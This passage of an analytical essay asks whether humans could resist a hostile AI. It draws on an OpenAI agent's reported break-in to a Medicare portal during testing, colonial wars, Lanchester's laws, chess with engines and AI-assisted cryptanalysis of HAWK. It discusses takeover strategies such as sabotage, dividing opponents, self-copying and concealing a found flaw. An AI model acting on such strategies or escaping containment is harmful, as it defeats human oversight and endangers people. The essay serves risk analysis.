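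OpenAI found the incident only when it went back through billions of test and training runs. It then waited another month because it wanted to finish investigating before giving agencies a detailed account, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). The company later said it should have shared its early findings sooner. It sent its warning to a public tip inbox that staff checked once a day.

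It took 88 days to confirm the flaw, and 83 of them had passed before anyone at Services Australia could have read the warning. Even if staff had confirmed the flaw as soon as the email arrived, they would have saved only about five days. The agent needed about an hour to break in, so it could have done much more in those 83 days.

The agent had no such aim. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or kept its access, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor. The delay is therefore a good measure of how long two organisations took to respond, but not of how they would have done against an opponent that was trying to win. OpenAI noticed its containment failure that September within 15 minutes, but it was monitoring the model live then, whereas it found the June break-in by reviewing old records.

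Changing the law takes longer than repairing a website. In November the Australian government announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could punish companies for failing to report cybersecurity incidents "rapidly". The government intends to introduce the legislation in 2027, more than six months after the break-in.

### Waiting for the physical world

An AI that thinks very fast would still have to wait for experiments, factories and transport. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes Covid-19 on 11 January 2020, and researchers had designed Moderna's vaccine by 13 January. US regulators authorised it on 18 December. Designing the vaccine thousands of times faster would have brought its authorisation forward by about two days out of 342. The other eleven months were spent mostly on trials, manufacturing and checks.

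One of Critch's readers pointed out that a drone needs 10,000 times as much kinetic energy to fly a hundred times faster, because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed. An AI that seized existing drones could aim them better and react sooner, but it could not make their motors turn a hundred times faster. It would also have to wait for people to answer when it tried to persuade them, although another reader replied that it could talk to thousands at once.

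These delays slow both sides. Suppose each new weapon or defence takes 100 days of physical work, and people also need 100 days to understand the problem and agree on what to do. An AI that needed almost no time to think would finish in 100 days, while people would take 200. So even if the AI thought ten million times faster than people, it would act only twice as fast. That is much less alarming than Critch's video suggests, although a side that was always twice as fast might still win a long conflict.

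A hostile AI might be able to skip some of the waiting. Much of the time spent on the vaccine went into making sure it was safe, and an AI designing a weapon would not need to protect its targets. It would still need to know that the weapon worked. People could also drop some precautions in an emergency, but they would suffer the consequences of any mistakes.

Speed would help an AI most where it could use machines that already exist. Breaking into a computer system requires no new factory, and the Medicare agent broke into one before most Australians were awake. Plans that require construction would take much longer. Another reader of Lee's review wondered whether an AI would have to spend a decade seeking planning approval for an extra 100 gigawatts of power. People could use that time to respond only if they understood what the construction was for. If a project took three years and people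 needed six months to agree on a response and carry it out, they would have to recognise the danger within the first two and a half years.

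## Colonial wars as tests of a moderate technological gap

Unlike the extinctions of large animals, the colonial wars were fought between humans who were equally able to learn, so the capability gap lay in weapons, organisation, resistance to disease and information. These wars are a test of what a moderate gap can achieve against opponents who can adapt. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* argues from three of them that an AI might be able to take over the world without being enormously superior to people.

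### Three small expeditions

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168. Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually had about a thousand European soldiers. All three attacked states that had far more people and wealth than they did. Cortés knew almost nothing about Mexico when he arrived, and all three men had enemies on their own side.

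Kokotajlo infers that "it isn't as implausible that a small AI takes over the world" as people sometimes think, provided circumstances are mildly favourable. He argues against the idea that an AI starting in one laboratory would need godlike technology to overcome everyone else. He does not estimate how likely a takeover is, and he says three historical cases prove nothing about AI.

Kokotajlo thinks the Europeans had better technology, but not by enough to explain their success. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it and gone home, even though they would have known the country far better. He concludes that experience also gave the conquerors an advantage in strategy and diplomacy. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, and Pizarro could learn from what Cortés had done.

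The thought experiment leaves out other Spanish advantages, though. The 500 warriors would have had no ships bringing more men and horses, and no resistance to smallpox. Their neighbours would also have seen them as members of a rival city, not as newcomers who might make useful partners.

### Mexico, 1519–1521

Cortés marched inland towards Tenochtitlan, the Mexica (Aztec) island capital of more than 200,000 people. On the way he fought the Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Mexica, and then allied with them. The emperor Moctezuma let the Spaniards into his city. They took him hostage, and Cortés tried to rule through him.

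Moctezuma was useful as a hostage for about seven months. In the spring of 1520 Cortés left for the coast to deal with a larger Spanish force that had come to arrest him. He defeated it and persuaded most of the survivors to join him. While he was away, his men massacred unarmed Mexica nobles at the Great Temple. The Mexica rose against them and chose a new ruler, Cuitláhuac, which made Moctezuma worthless as a hostage. When the Spaniards tried to slip out of the city on the night of 30 June, Mexica warriors killed half of them and thousands of their allies, according to lecture notes from the University of Warwick.

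Smallpox then reached the capital and killed Cuitláhuac. Cortés probably did not bring it on his own ships, because symptoms appear within a week or two and nobody recorded a case among his crew, according to EBSCO's *Smallpox Kills Thousands of Indigenous Americans*. It more likely came with the force sent to arrest him. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Making Historical Arguments* considers European viruses at least as important as military technology. Kokotajlo thinks the viruses had fairly little to do with the victory, since smallpox also killed Cortés's allies, and Cortés still had to fight his way into the city against a huge army. But most adult Spaniards had survived smallpox as children, so the epidemic killed Indigenous commanders on both sides and left the Spanish ones alive.

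During the siege of 1521, the Mexica mounted captured Spanish swords on poles to use against horses. They drove stakes into the lake bed to trap the Spaniards' boats and learned to dodge from side to side when cannon fired. The Spaniards adapted too. Kokotajlo mentions in a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, that many of them gave up their metal armour for the Mexica's quilted cotton, which was more comfortable and almost as good.

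By then Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 Indigenous warriors, against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders. Spaniards made up about 1% of his army, and the two sides may have been roughly equal in size. Mexico is therefore a good example of a small group ending up in charge of a large coalition, rather than of 500 men overpowering an empire. In his talk, Kokotajlo describes takeover this way, as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings allies for the next. One reader compared it to the spread of a disease. Once the advantage passes some threshold, the number of people a conqueror can subdue depends more on how many people there are to subdue than on the size of the advantage.

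### Peru and Manco Inca

The Inca empire was emerging from an epidemic and a civil war when Pizarro arrived. In November 1532, Pizarro invited Atahualpa, who had just defeated his brother, to a meeting at Cajamarca, ambushed his attendants and captured him. The Inca armies nearby did not attack while the Spaniards held their emperor. Pizarro collected an enormous ransom, killed Atahualpa anyway and put another of Atahualpa's brothers, Manco Inca, on the throne.

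One reader of Kokotajlo's talk mentioned Jared Diamond's argument that the kidnapping of Atahualpa was unlike anything the Incas had experienced. If so, it resembles the strategies that people expect from a superintelligence. Another reader replied that the Incas understood deception, and that European kings with libraries full of history had fallen for ambushes too. The Spaniards had the advantage of experience, because seizing a local ruler was a standard technique they had practised in the Caribbean and Mexico, while Atahualpa was meeting Europeans for the first time.

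Manco rebelled in 1536, three and a half years after Cajamarca, and by then his forces had learned a good deal about fighting the Spaniards. They besieged 190 Spaniards and several thousand Indigenous allies in Cuzco. To stop the cavalry, they dug pits, fought on steep ground and threw weighted cords that tangled the horses' legs. In the mountains, they wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements. When the Spaniards attacked Manco's headquarters at Ollantaytambo in January 1537, his men flooded the plain until the water reached the horses' girths, then counterattacked, some of them with Spanish swords. Manco rode a captured horse. The Incas also forced prisoners to make gunpowder, according to a recent history of the conquest cited in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck, 2024).

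These countermeasures worked, but Manco still failed to retake Cuzco. Tens of thousands of Andean people, many from groups the Incas had conquered, fought against him at Ollantaytambo. He lifted the siege of Cuzco as morale fell among his soldiers, who were mostly farmers, and another Spanish army approached from Chile. He retreated to the forested region of Vilcabamba, where an independent Inca state survived until 1572.

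### Steel, allies and ships

The historian Matthew Restall argues in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) that guns mattered little in these wars. In a passage reproduced in Far Outliers' *Germs and Steel, Not Guns, Aided Early Conquistadors* (2012), he explains that the Spaniards had few cannon and no roads to move them on. Humidity ruined the powder, and a soldier with an early handgun was lucky to fire once before he had to use it as a club. The steel sword was the weapon that clearly worked, because it had a longer reach than Andean clubs and did not shatter like the obsidian blades of Mexico.

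Restall attributes most of the outcome to disease, Indigenous disunity and steel, and thinks the expeditions would very probably have failed if any one of them had been missing. In *Heroics of social climbing cowboys* (Times Higher Education, 2004), a review of Restall's book, the art historian Samuel Edgerton objects that Restall underrates mounted lancers, against whom the Mexica and Incas had "no effective defence". That is true of open ground in the early years, but Manco's men found defences within four years.

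Restall also contradicts Kokotajlo on how often the conquistadors failed. Kokotajlo denies that they had many failures and only a few successes, but according to Restall, failed expeditions outnumbered successful ones. The Spaniards needed almost twenty years to take much of Yucatán, and the last independent Maya kingdom held out until 1697. Pedro de Alvarado, one of Cortés's captains, lost many of his followers to cold in the Andes in 1534 and came home without a conquest.

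A high failure rate makes each attempt less alarming, but the weaker side is still in danger because a single success can be enough to defeat it. When an expedition failed, Spain lost a few hundred men, but the first one the Mexica failed to stop destroyed their state.

It is also unclear whether the Spaniards were using local leaders or being used by them. Dyck notes that Restall now regrets the phrase "native allies", because local leaders often sought out the Spaniards for their own purposes. The Tlaxcalans, for example, wanted to defeat the Mexica and did. This weakens the case that the Spaniards were exceptionally cunning, but it makes the precedent more worrying in another way, because a newcomer may not need to manipulate anyone if existing rivals are already looking for a powerful ally. Kokotajlo imagines AI advisers coming to power through a human faction that expects to win with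 their help.

The political scientist J. C. Sharman questions the wider story of European superiority in *Empires of the Weak* (2019). In an earlier article, *Myths of military revolution*, he notes that the new tactics and huge armies that transformed war in Europe were absent from European expeditions overseas. He attributes European expansion before industrialisation to local support and, above all, to Europeans' deference to powerful Asian and African states. According to the summary of *Empires of the Weak* in Arab News' *What We Are Reading Today*, Europeans gained supremacy at sea partly "by default", because rulers who cared mostly about land had little interest in contesting it.

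Sharman's account fits Albuquerque well. Albuquerque took Goa, Malacca and Hormuz, but these were ports, and he never tried to conquer the empires inland. His attack on Aden in 1513 failed, so Portugal could not close the Red Sea to its competitors. His conquests are a good precedent for an AI that gains control of something valuable that governments are neglecting, but a weaker one for an AI that takes over the governments. Sharman probably understates European advantages in the late eighteenth century, when the British East India Company combined sea power with more revenue than any other power in India.

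### Horses in Chile and trenches in New Zealand

The Mapuche of southern Chile had far longer to adapt than the Mexica, and used the time well. Lautaro, a young Mapuche, learned how the Spaniards handled their horses while he was a captive servant in the household of the Spanish governor, Pedro de Valdivia. After escaping, he sent fresh groups of warriors into battle one after another until the horses and riders were exhausted. His forces killed Valdivia and all the Spaniards with him in 1553. Within a few decades, the Mapuche had large herds of horses and their own cavalry.

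In 1598 the Mapuche killed another governor, and over the next few years they drove the Spaniards out of seven towns south of the Biobío river. Spain accepted the river as a frontier in 1641. The Mapuche had also lost many people to epidemics, but they had no emperor for the Spaniards to capture, and when one community made peace, the others could go on fighting. They adapted successfully to Spanish soldiers for three centuries, but this did not protect their independence from the Chilean army, which used modern rifles, railways and the telegraph to occupy their land between 1861 and 1883.

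Māori communities in New Zealand bought muskets from traders and fought one another with them for decades before they fought the British. They rebuilt their pā, or fortified settlements, to withstand gunfire, with trenches, underground shelters and fences that hid the defenders. In April 1864 about 1,700 British troops attacked one of these, Gate Pā, which had roughly 230 defenders. After a day of heavy bombardment, the British assumed few defenders were still alive and stormed the pā. The defenders came out of their shelters, drove the British back and killed about 30 soldiers, then left during the night.

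Less than eight weeks later, British troops found many of the same Māori digging new trenches at Te Ranga. The defenders knew exactly what to build, but the British attacked before they could finish and killed more than 100 of them. Māori fighters also had to go home to plant crops, while Britain kept thousands of professional soldiers in the field. Some Māori groups fought on the British side. The government confiscated more than a million hectares of Māori land.

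### Isandlwana, Adwa and Omdurman

At Isandlwana on 22 January 1879, about 20,000 Zulus attacked a British camp of some 1,800 soldiers, including African troops. The defenders had modern rifles and two field guns, while most of the Zulus relied on spears. The Zulu army had approached unseen while the British commander was away with much of his force. It killed more than 1,300 people in the camp, but probably lost at least 1,000 of its own.

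Both sides adapted afterwards, but only Britain could replace its losses. Reinforcements arrived by ship, and British commanders stopped leaving camps undefended. At Ulundi 163 days later, a British force of about 5,000 formed a hollow square with artillery and machine guns and defeated the Zulu army in less than an hour. They killed more than 1,000 Zulus and lost about a dozen men. The British captured King Cetshwayo the next month and broke up his kingdom.

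Ethiopia had more time and much better access to weapons. Italy began expanding from the Red Sea coast in 1885, and Emperor Menelik II spent the following decade buying rifles and cannon from several European countries, including Italy while it hoped to make him a client. At Adwa on 1 March 1896, about 100,000 Ethiopians, most of them with firearms, faced fewer than 18,000 Italian and Eritrean troops. The Italian brigades lost contact with one another in the mountains, and the Ethiopians defeated them separately, killing about 6,000 men. Once both armies had modern rifles, Ethiopia's advantage in numbers mattered much more, as Lanchester's laws describe.

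The victory at Adwa kept Ethiopia independent for four decades. In 1935 Italy invaded again with tanks, poison gas and hundreds of aircraft, while Ethiopia had only a handful of planes. Italian troops entered Addis Ababa seven months later. A weaker side that closes the gap by buying weapons falls behind again when the stronger side develops new ones.

Owning modern rifles is also not enough. The Mahdists, who ruled Sudan, had captured thousands of them in the 1880s, when they destroyed an Egyptian army and took Khartoum. But they had few spare parts, and their homemade cartridges were poor. At Omdurman on 2 September 1898, about 52,000 Mahdists faced 26,000 British, Egyptian and Sudanese troops with artillery, machine guns and river gunboats. Some Mahdist commanders wanted to attack at night, but their ruler chose to advance in daylight over open ground. About 10,800 Mahdists and 48 soldiers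 on the other side died, a ratio of 225 to one.

Japan adapted before it had to fight for its survival. Its leaders had seen Britain defeat China in 1842, and American warships forced them to open their ports in the 1850s. The Meiji government, which took power in 1868, hired foreign engineers, sent students abroad and built a conscript army. In 1905, 52 years after the American ships first arrived, Japan defeated Russia. Japan had time to adapt because the Western powers mostly wanted to trade with it and did not try to conquer it.

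### How often weaker sides win

Famous battles cannot show how often weaker sides win. In *How the Weak Win Wars*, Arreguín-Toft (2001) studied wars since 1800 in which one side was much stronger. He measured each side's strength by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces, then halved the stronger side's figure because stronger countries usually have commitments elsewhere. He kept the wars in which the halved figure was still at least five times the weaker side's. A country with 3.2 times as many people and 3.2 times as many soldiers as its opponent would just qualify. For the United States and North Vietnam in 1965, the ratio was about 50 to one.

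Weaker sides won nearly 30% of these wars, and they won more often as time went on. The French Ministry of Defence's *Fiche de lecture « How the Weak Win Wars »* (2013) reproduces the figures from his later book:

| Period | Wars | Won by the weaker side |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 11.8% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 20.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 34.9% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 51.2% |

These figures somewhat overstate the weaker side's success, because Arreguín-Toft counts stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the stronger side. His measure of strength also leaves out technology, so the figures are better evidence about an advantage in numbers than about the kind of technological gap that mattered at Omdurman.

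He explains the results by whether the two sides used the same type of strategy. A direct strategy tries to destroy the enemy's armed forces or stop them from taking territory. An indirect strategy tries to destroy the enemy's will to fight, which the weaker side does through guerrilla warfare and the stronger side by attacking civilians. If both sides use the same approach, nothing offsets the stronger side's advantage, and it won 76% of such wars. If they use opposite approaches, the war tends to drag on until the stronger side gives up, and the weaker side won 63% of these. Opposite-approach wars lasted 4.9 years on average, compared with 2.7 for same-approach wars.

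The United States' war in Vietnam shows both patterns. North Vietnamese units usually lost pitched battles against American forces. They began fighting so close to the Americans that artillery and aircraft could not fire without hitting both sides, and North Vietnam put more effort into guerrilla warfare. These changes limited what the Americans could achieve with their strength, even though North Vietnam had not become stronger.

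Strategy seems to explain much less of the change over time. Opposite approaches rose from 5.9% of the wars in the first half of the nineteenth century to 22.2% after 1950. If p is that share, the win rates above predict that weaker sides should win

0.63p + 0.24(1 − p)

of all wars. This gives 26% for the early period and 33% for the late one, whereas the actual figure rose from 12% to 51%. Other changes must have mattered more, perhaps the spread of cheap modern weapons and the growth of nationalism, which Arreguín-Toft discusses as rival explanations.

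Guerrilla warfare also depends on the enemy's restraint. Fighters who hide among civilians leave their families and farms within the enemy's reach. Between 1830 and 1859, Russia fought Muslim peoples in the Caucasus who ambushed its columns from the forests of Chechnya. The Russians eventually cut down the forests, brought up heavy artillery and destroyed the mountain strongholds. In South Africa, the British put Boer civilians in concentration camps, where as many as 28,000 women and children died, and the Boer guerrillas surrendered. A hostile AI might have no public to grow tired of the war and no wish to spare civilians, so the record of guerrillas against human governments could give false hope.

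### What decided the outcomes

The cases differ in several ways at once:

| Weaker side | Time to adapt | Access to the stronger side's weapons | Unity | Disease | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexica | 2 years | A few captured swords | Many neighbours joined the enemy | Smallpox during the war | Conquered |
| Incas | About 4 years before the siege of Cuzco | Some horses and swords | Civil war, then many Andean enemies | Epidemic before the invasion | Conquered, except Vilcabamba until 1572 |
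| Mapuche | About 50 years | Herds of horses | No central ruler, but wide cooperation | Several epidemics | Independent until the 1880s |
| Māori | Decades | Bought muskets | Some groups fought for Britain | Many deaths before the wars | Won battles, lost much of their land |
| Zulus | 6 months | Old muskets, some captured rifles | Mostly united | Little effect | Conquered |
| Ethiopians | About 11 years | Bought rifles and cannon | United for the campaign | Cattle plague and famine | Won in 1896 |
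| Mahdists | 13 years after taking Khartoum | Captured rifles, poor ammunition | Partly united | Some epidemics and famine | Conquered |
| Japanese | About 50 years | Bought weapons, then made them | United after a civil war | Little effect | Never colonised |

Having more time to respond helped, as the response-time rule would predict, but it helped much only when people could also get weapons and organise themselves. The Mahdists, for example, had longer than the Ethiopians and did far worse. Unity was also valuable, but it could not save the Zulus, who had only six months. Disease did great damage in the Americas, yet the Mapuche kept Spain out despite epidemics.

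Eight famous cases are far too few to show how much each factor contributed, especially since the factors affect one another. Epidemics kill rulers and start succession disputes, and a united country can buy weapons more easily. But the table is evidence against any simple rule that the better-equipped side wins, or that people can always adapt. If people had several years between noticing a hostile AI and a decisive attack, could use equally good technology and stayed united, their position would be more like Ethiopia's than Mexico's.

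### From rifles to superintelligence

The Ethiopians could buy and use the same weapons as the Italians, and Japanese students could learn engineering from the people who had invented the machines, because they all had the same kind of brain. If an AI's main advantage were its thinking, people could capture its equipment without being able to plan as it did. They might copy the AI itself, but they would have to find out whether the copy would work for them.

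A larger gap could also change the conditions that decided the colonial wars. Smallpox and the Inca civil war were mostly luck for the invaders, but a far more capable opponent might spread a disease or divide its enemies on purpose. It might also act too quickly for anyone to buy weapons or train an army. The victories of the Mapuche and Ethiopians therefore cannot show that people would withstand a superintelligence. The conquest of Mexico supports Kokotajlo's more modest claim that conquest does not always require a large gap.

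The conquerors also wanted to rule people rather than replace them. Spanish settlers depended on Indigenous farmers for food and labour, and usually left local rulers in place to collect tribute. An AI would have a similar reason for restraint only while it needed human workers.

In other respects the comparison makes an AI look more dangerous than it might be. Cortés arrived from outside, and the Mexica could not reach the ports and workshops that his side depended on. A new AI would start on computers that people own and can switch off. Its position would be closer to that of the Spaniards shipwrecked in Yucatán in 1511. They knew much of what Cortés's men knew, but the Maya captured them, and only two were still alive when Cortés arrived eight years later. Jerónimo de Aguilar had been a slave and became Cortés's interpreter. Gonzalo Guerrero had married into a Maya family and refused to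 leave, and Spanish chroniclers later blamed him for teaching the Maya how to fight the Spanish. Unlike either man, an AI could copy itself instead of waiting years for others to arrive.

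## Whether human tools, numbers and AI assistants narrow the gap

The Spaniards shipwrecked in Yucatán were helpless largely because there were so few of them, and a new AI would also be surrounded by people. Sceptics expect a hostile AI to face billions of people with machines, including other AIs. If so, comparing it with an unaided human brain exaggerates the gap, as Barak and Edelman argue. The degree of exaggeration depends on how much numbers and tools help against a more skilled opponent.

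### Outnumbered ten to one

In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published two simple models of how numbers trade off against quality in battle, where quality means how quickly one fighter can put enemies out of action.

The linear law describes fighting with spears in a tight formation, where each soldier can fight only one enemy at a time and the rest wait. A side's fighting strength is then its quality multiplied by its numbers, so a side outnumbered ten to one needs ten times the quality to be an even match. The same law applies when both sides fire blindly into an area, because the larger side fires more shots but also gives the enemy more people to hit.

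The square law applies when everyone can aim at any enemy, as with rifles in open country. If the sides have A and B soldiers of quality α and β, they lose soldiers at these rates:

A's losses per minute = βB

B's losses per minute = αA

The quantity αA² − βB² therefore stays constant throughout the battle, so the side with the larger value of quality times numbers squared wins. A side outnumbered ten to one now needs 100 times the quality to be evenly matched, because ten enemies are shooting at each of its soldiers while each enemy faces only a tenth of one soldier's fire.

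Suppose 1,000 soldiers fight 100 of equal quality until the smaller force is gone. Under Lanchester's linear law, the larger force loses 100 soldiers. Under his square law, it has √(1,000² − 100²), or about 995, left, so it loses about five.

Real battles mix the two kinds of fighting, so some modellers use a power of 1.5 as a compromise. A side outnumbered ten to one would then need about 32 times the quality. The American military analyst Robert Helmbold concluded from historical battles that the ratio of numbers is a poor guide to who will win. At Omdurman, for example, the side with half as many soldiers won easily because it had machine guns and artillery.

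Both laws assume that the two sides are already fighting and that losses build up gradually. A surprise attack breaks these assumptions. On 5 June 1967, Israel's air force destroyed about 300 Egyptian aircraft, most of them on the ground, and lost about 20 of its own. Egypt had more combat aircraft than Israel, but this did not help because aircraft on the ground cannot shoot back. Sabotage has a similar effect. An AI that disabled an army's communications or fuel supply before the fighting began might never have to fight most of the army's soldiers.

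People would outnumber the 300 million AI copies in Karnofsky's scenario by roughly 27 to one. If the square law applied, each copy would have to be about 730 times as effective as a person to match them. But most people could not take part in a conflict over computer networks, just as soldiers at the back of a formation cannot use their spears. With enough hardware, the AIs could also outnumber humanity after five doublings, while people need decades to double their numbers.

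### Bringing numbers to bear

The square law also assumes that the larger side fights together. If the 100 soldiers could fight their 1,000 enemies in ten successive groups of 100, they would need only a little more than ten times the quality to beat them all, instead of 100 times. Generals have long tried to fight enemy armies one part at a time, as the Ethiopians did at Adwa. An AI that dealt with one country at a time, or kept rival governments from cooperating, would gain the same advantage.

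Large numbers of people are harder to use in planning than in shooting. In 1999 Garry Kasparov played a game of chess over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who chose each move by vote. He won after four months and 62 moves. He would have easily beaten nearly all of the voters individually, but he wrote that he had never put so much effort into any other game.

The World Team was so much stronger than its average member because a few strong players analysed the position, discussed it online and persuaded the rest to follow them. Some also used chess programs. The other voters added little analysis, since ten people who can each see three moves ahead cannot together see 30. The team had to discuss its plans in public, and Kasparov later admitted that he had been reading its forum. Billions of people coordinating against an AI would face this problem on a much larger scale, unless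 they could keep their messages secret from it.

### Chess players with engines

A year before that game, in June 1998, Kasparov played the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a format he called advanced chess. Both players could use a chess engine, and each had an hour per game. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but with them they drew 3–3. The engines calculated tactics for both players, so Kasparov could no longer win by calculating better.

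Kasparov also noticed that in advanced chess "it's all over once someone gets a won position", because a player with an engine is unlikely to blunder it away. Good tools therefore help a side keep an advantage, but may do little for a side that gets them after it has started losing.

In the following decade, teams of people and engines often did better than either alone. In 2005 two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won an online tournament open to any combination of people and programs, beating grandmasters who also had engines. Their computers were ordinary, but they were very good at using them, for example at knowing which positions to have the engines examine more deeply. The same year, the correspondence player Arno Nickel, who had engines of his own and many months to think, won two games and drew one against Hydra, then the most powerful chess supercomputer.

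These successes lasted until engines played just as well without human help. A person who overrules an engine improves the team's play only if the changes are right more often than wrong, and this became rarer as engines got better at judging long-term plans. By 2013 the economist Tyler Cowen and others found it hard to see much advantage in adding a person. In a large open tournament in 2017, an engine playing alone came first and the best human-engine team came third. One tournament is weak evidence, but the result fits the trend. In 2018 the writer James Bridle still claimed that an average player with an average computer could beat the most sophisticated supercomputer, but that claim was much closer to the truth in 2005.

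People remained useful partners to chess engines for roughly 15 to 20 years after Kasparov lost to Deep Blue, but there is no reason to expect the same interval in other fields. Chess engines improved steadily, and their human partners had time to learn the engines' weaknesses. A person working with a language model may have to relearn its weaknesses with every new version.

### Why correspondence players draw

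In correspondence chess, players have days to think about each move. The main international federation allows engines, and the top players all use excellent ones.

Before engines were strong, good correspondence players won often. Jon Edwards, an American champion, recalls in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* that Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship in the 1960s with 12 more wins than losses, three points ahead of anyone else. Edwards won the 32nd championship, which finished in October 2022, with two wins and 14 draws. According to The Spectator Australia, one of those wins apparently came from an opponent's clerical error when entering a move, and the other came against a player who seems to have forfeited nearly every game. Of the 120 games that didn't involve that player, only one had an ordinary decisive result. Edwards spent thousands of hours trying to win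 another game and failed.

In the forum discussion *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, one player reports many draws even among people rated perhaps 400 points lower. The player also recalls a tournament with 54 draws and one decisive game.

This is good evidence for the sceptics' claim that a person with an equal tool does not lose. It is also good evidence that the results depend mainly on the tool. Thousands of hours of effort by one of the world's best correspondence players made hardly any difference to his results, so even an amateur who merely copied an engine's moves, as Lee suggests, would probably draw almost every game at this speed.

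However, correspondence players benefit from features of chess that a conflict might not have. They start level, and a game between level sides usually ends in a draw if neither makes a serious mistake. In a conflict, an opponent with a new weapon might make a draw impossible. Correspondence players can also trust that an engine such as Stockfish isn't secretly favoring the other side.

### Power without greater intelligence

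In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the debate should be about power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, rather than intelligence. Like Vinding, they attribute human power mainly to tools and institutions rather than better brains, and they see AI as another such tool. They consider "superintelligence", as usually described, incoherent, and they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with its help.

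In chess, this last claim is true only because a person can copy the engine's moves, and we cannot infer from it what would happen if the engine had goals of its own. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore depends heavily on people staying in control of their AI.

*AI as Normal Technology* predicts that people will stay in control by several means, including audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and giving each system only the access it needs for its task. Engineers already use such methods to limit the damage from unreliable machines and dishonest employees. The essay also predicts that AI will not do much better than people with AI assistance at forecasting or persuasion. Barak and Edelman's argument about unpredictable systems supports the forecasting claim, but it is less clear why a person would improve an AI's attempts at persuasion.

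Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, because companies have to build products around it and reorganise their work. But in a May 2026 post on their newsletter, they explained that their argument about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same ability, and on how well society can absorb attacks. It does not rely on slow adoption, because an attacker can use a new ability without waiting for any organisation to change.

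Defenders often have to wait for organisations to change. A criminal can use a new hacking model on the day it comes out, while a hospital may need months to approve and install one that protects its systems. Slow adoption would therefore protect people's jobs but leave them more exposed to attack. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to invest in many separate defences rather than rely on keeping dangerous models out of the wrong hands. They concede that governments have so far been reluctant to do this.

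*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 essay on LessWrong, objects that a gradual effect on the economy does not show that AI is like earlier technologies. That is fair, since things quite unlike earlier technologies, such as a growing child, also change gradually. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe their view and the superintelligence view as worldviews, each of which can seem obviously true to people who hold it. They are surprised that disappointment with one product, GPT-5, brought them new supporters. But evidence can bear on parts of the dispute, such as whether adding a person to an AI improves its results, as it did in chess until about ten years ago.

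### The attack on HAWK

In July 2026, cryptographers saw how quickly people and AI can adapt together. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which prove that a message or website is authentic. Its designers hoped it would remain secure against quantum computers. It had survived two years of expert review, but nobody was using it yet.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how one researcher and several copies of Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company had not made generally available, found a much faster attack. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly advised on organising the work. One copy of Claude rejected the crucial idea too early, a second found a way to use it, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed that it worked. Finding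 and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

HAWK hides its secret key in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Claude found a symmetry in the lattice that makes the key easier to search for. For the smallest version of HAWK, this cut the expected work from about 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack, and doubling the key size would restore the lost security. But HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency, and larger keys would have made it uncompetitive.

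Anthropic showed HAWK's designers the attack in June and published it on 28 July. The designers withdrew HAWK from the competition the next day, about 17 hours after publication according to Qtonic Quantum's *AI Cryptanalysis / Post-Quantum Standards* (2026). They had had at least four weeks to examine the attack, so the withdrawal is evidence of a response within weeks rather than a day, which is still fast.

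AI had also helped to defend HAWK earlier that summer. On 25 June another group published an attack that they believed might break the scheme completely if four mathematical assumptions held. The cryptographer Markku-Juhani Saarinen tested the attack with models from Anthropic and OpenAI over about 48 hours. Saarinen (2026) reports in *On AI & Cryptanalysis* that it succeeded 17 times in 2,467 tries on a toy version of the problem and never in 51 tries on one twice as large. Saarinen traced the failure to the fourth assumption and published the result ten days after the original paper. Cong Ling, who had helped propose the attack, concluded from the summer's events that humans can make mistakes and are slower than AI.

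Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that three or four earlier attacks by other researchers had come very close, and that the last step is often easier than finding the right direction. Someone working without the model reached similar results later that week. This makes the case better evidence that AI can speed up a search people have already begun than that it can find weaknesses they would never have found.

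Anthropic also helped HAWK's designers more than most attackers would. It warned them privately, published its method and provided code that anyone could run to check it. A hostile AI would have had good reason to keep quiet until banks and governments had adopted HAWK. Once they noticed the problem, they would have needed years to replace it.

### When the assistants fall short

People defending themselves with AI might not have an assistant as capable as their opponent. The cryptographer Matthew Green remarks in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that he has neither access to Mythos nor $100,000 to spend. If the hostile AI were a company's newest model, the defenders might have only the previous one. Kapoor and Narayanan think rival countries can match the leading models within months, which would limit the gap. But Anthropic reports that within a year, language models went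 from failing at the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed, so even a few months' lead might matter.

How much a weaker AI assistant disadvantages its users depends partly on how hard the task is. The Hacker News (2026) reports results for five models on CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 code-breaking tasks. Each model broke between 65% and 86% of the easier group of schemes. Of the full-strength schemes, the weakest model broke six and the strongest broke 12. The highest score was therefore about a third above the lowest on the easier schemes, but double the lowest on the full-strength ones. Defenders with a somewhat weaker model might stop most routine attacks but miss the few that only the best model could find.

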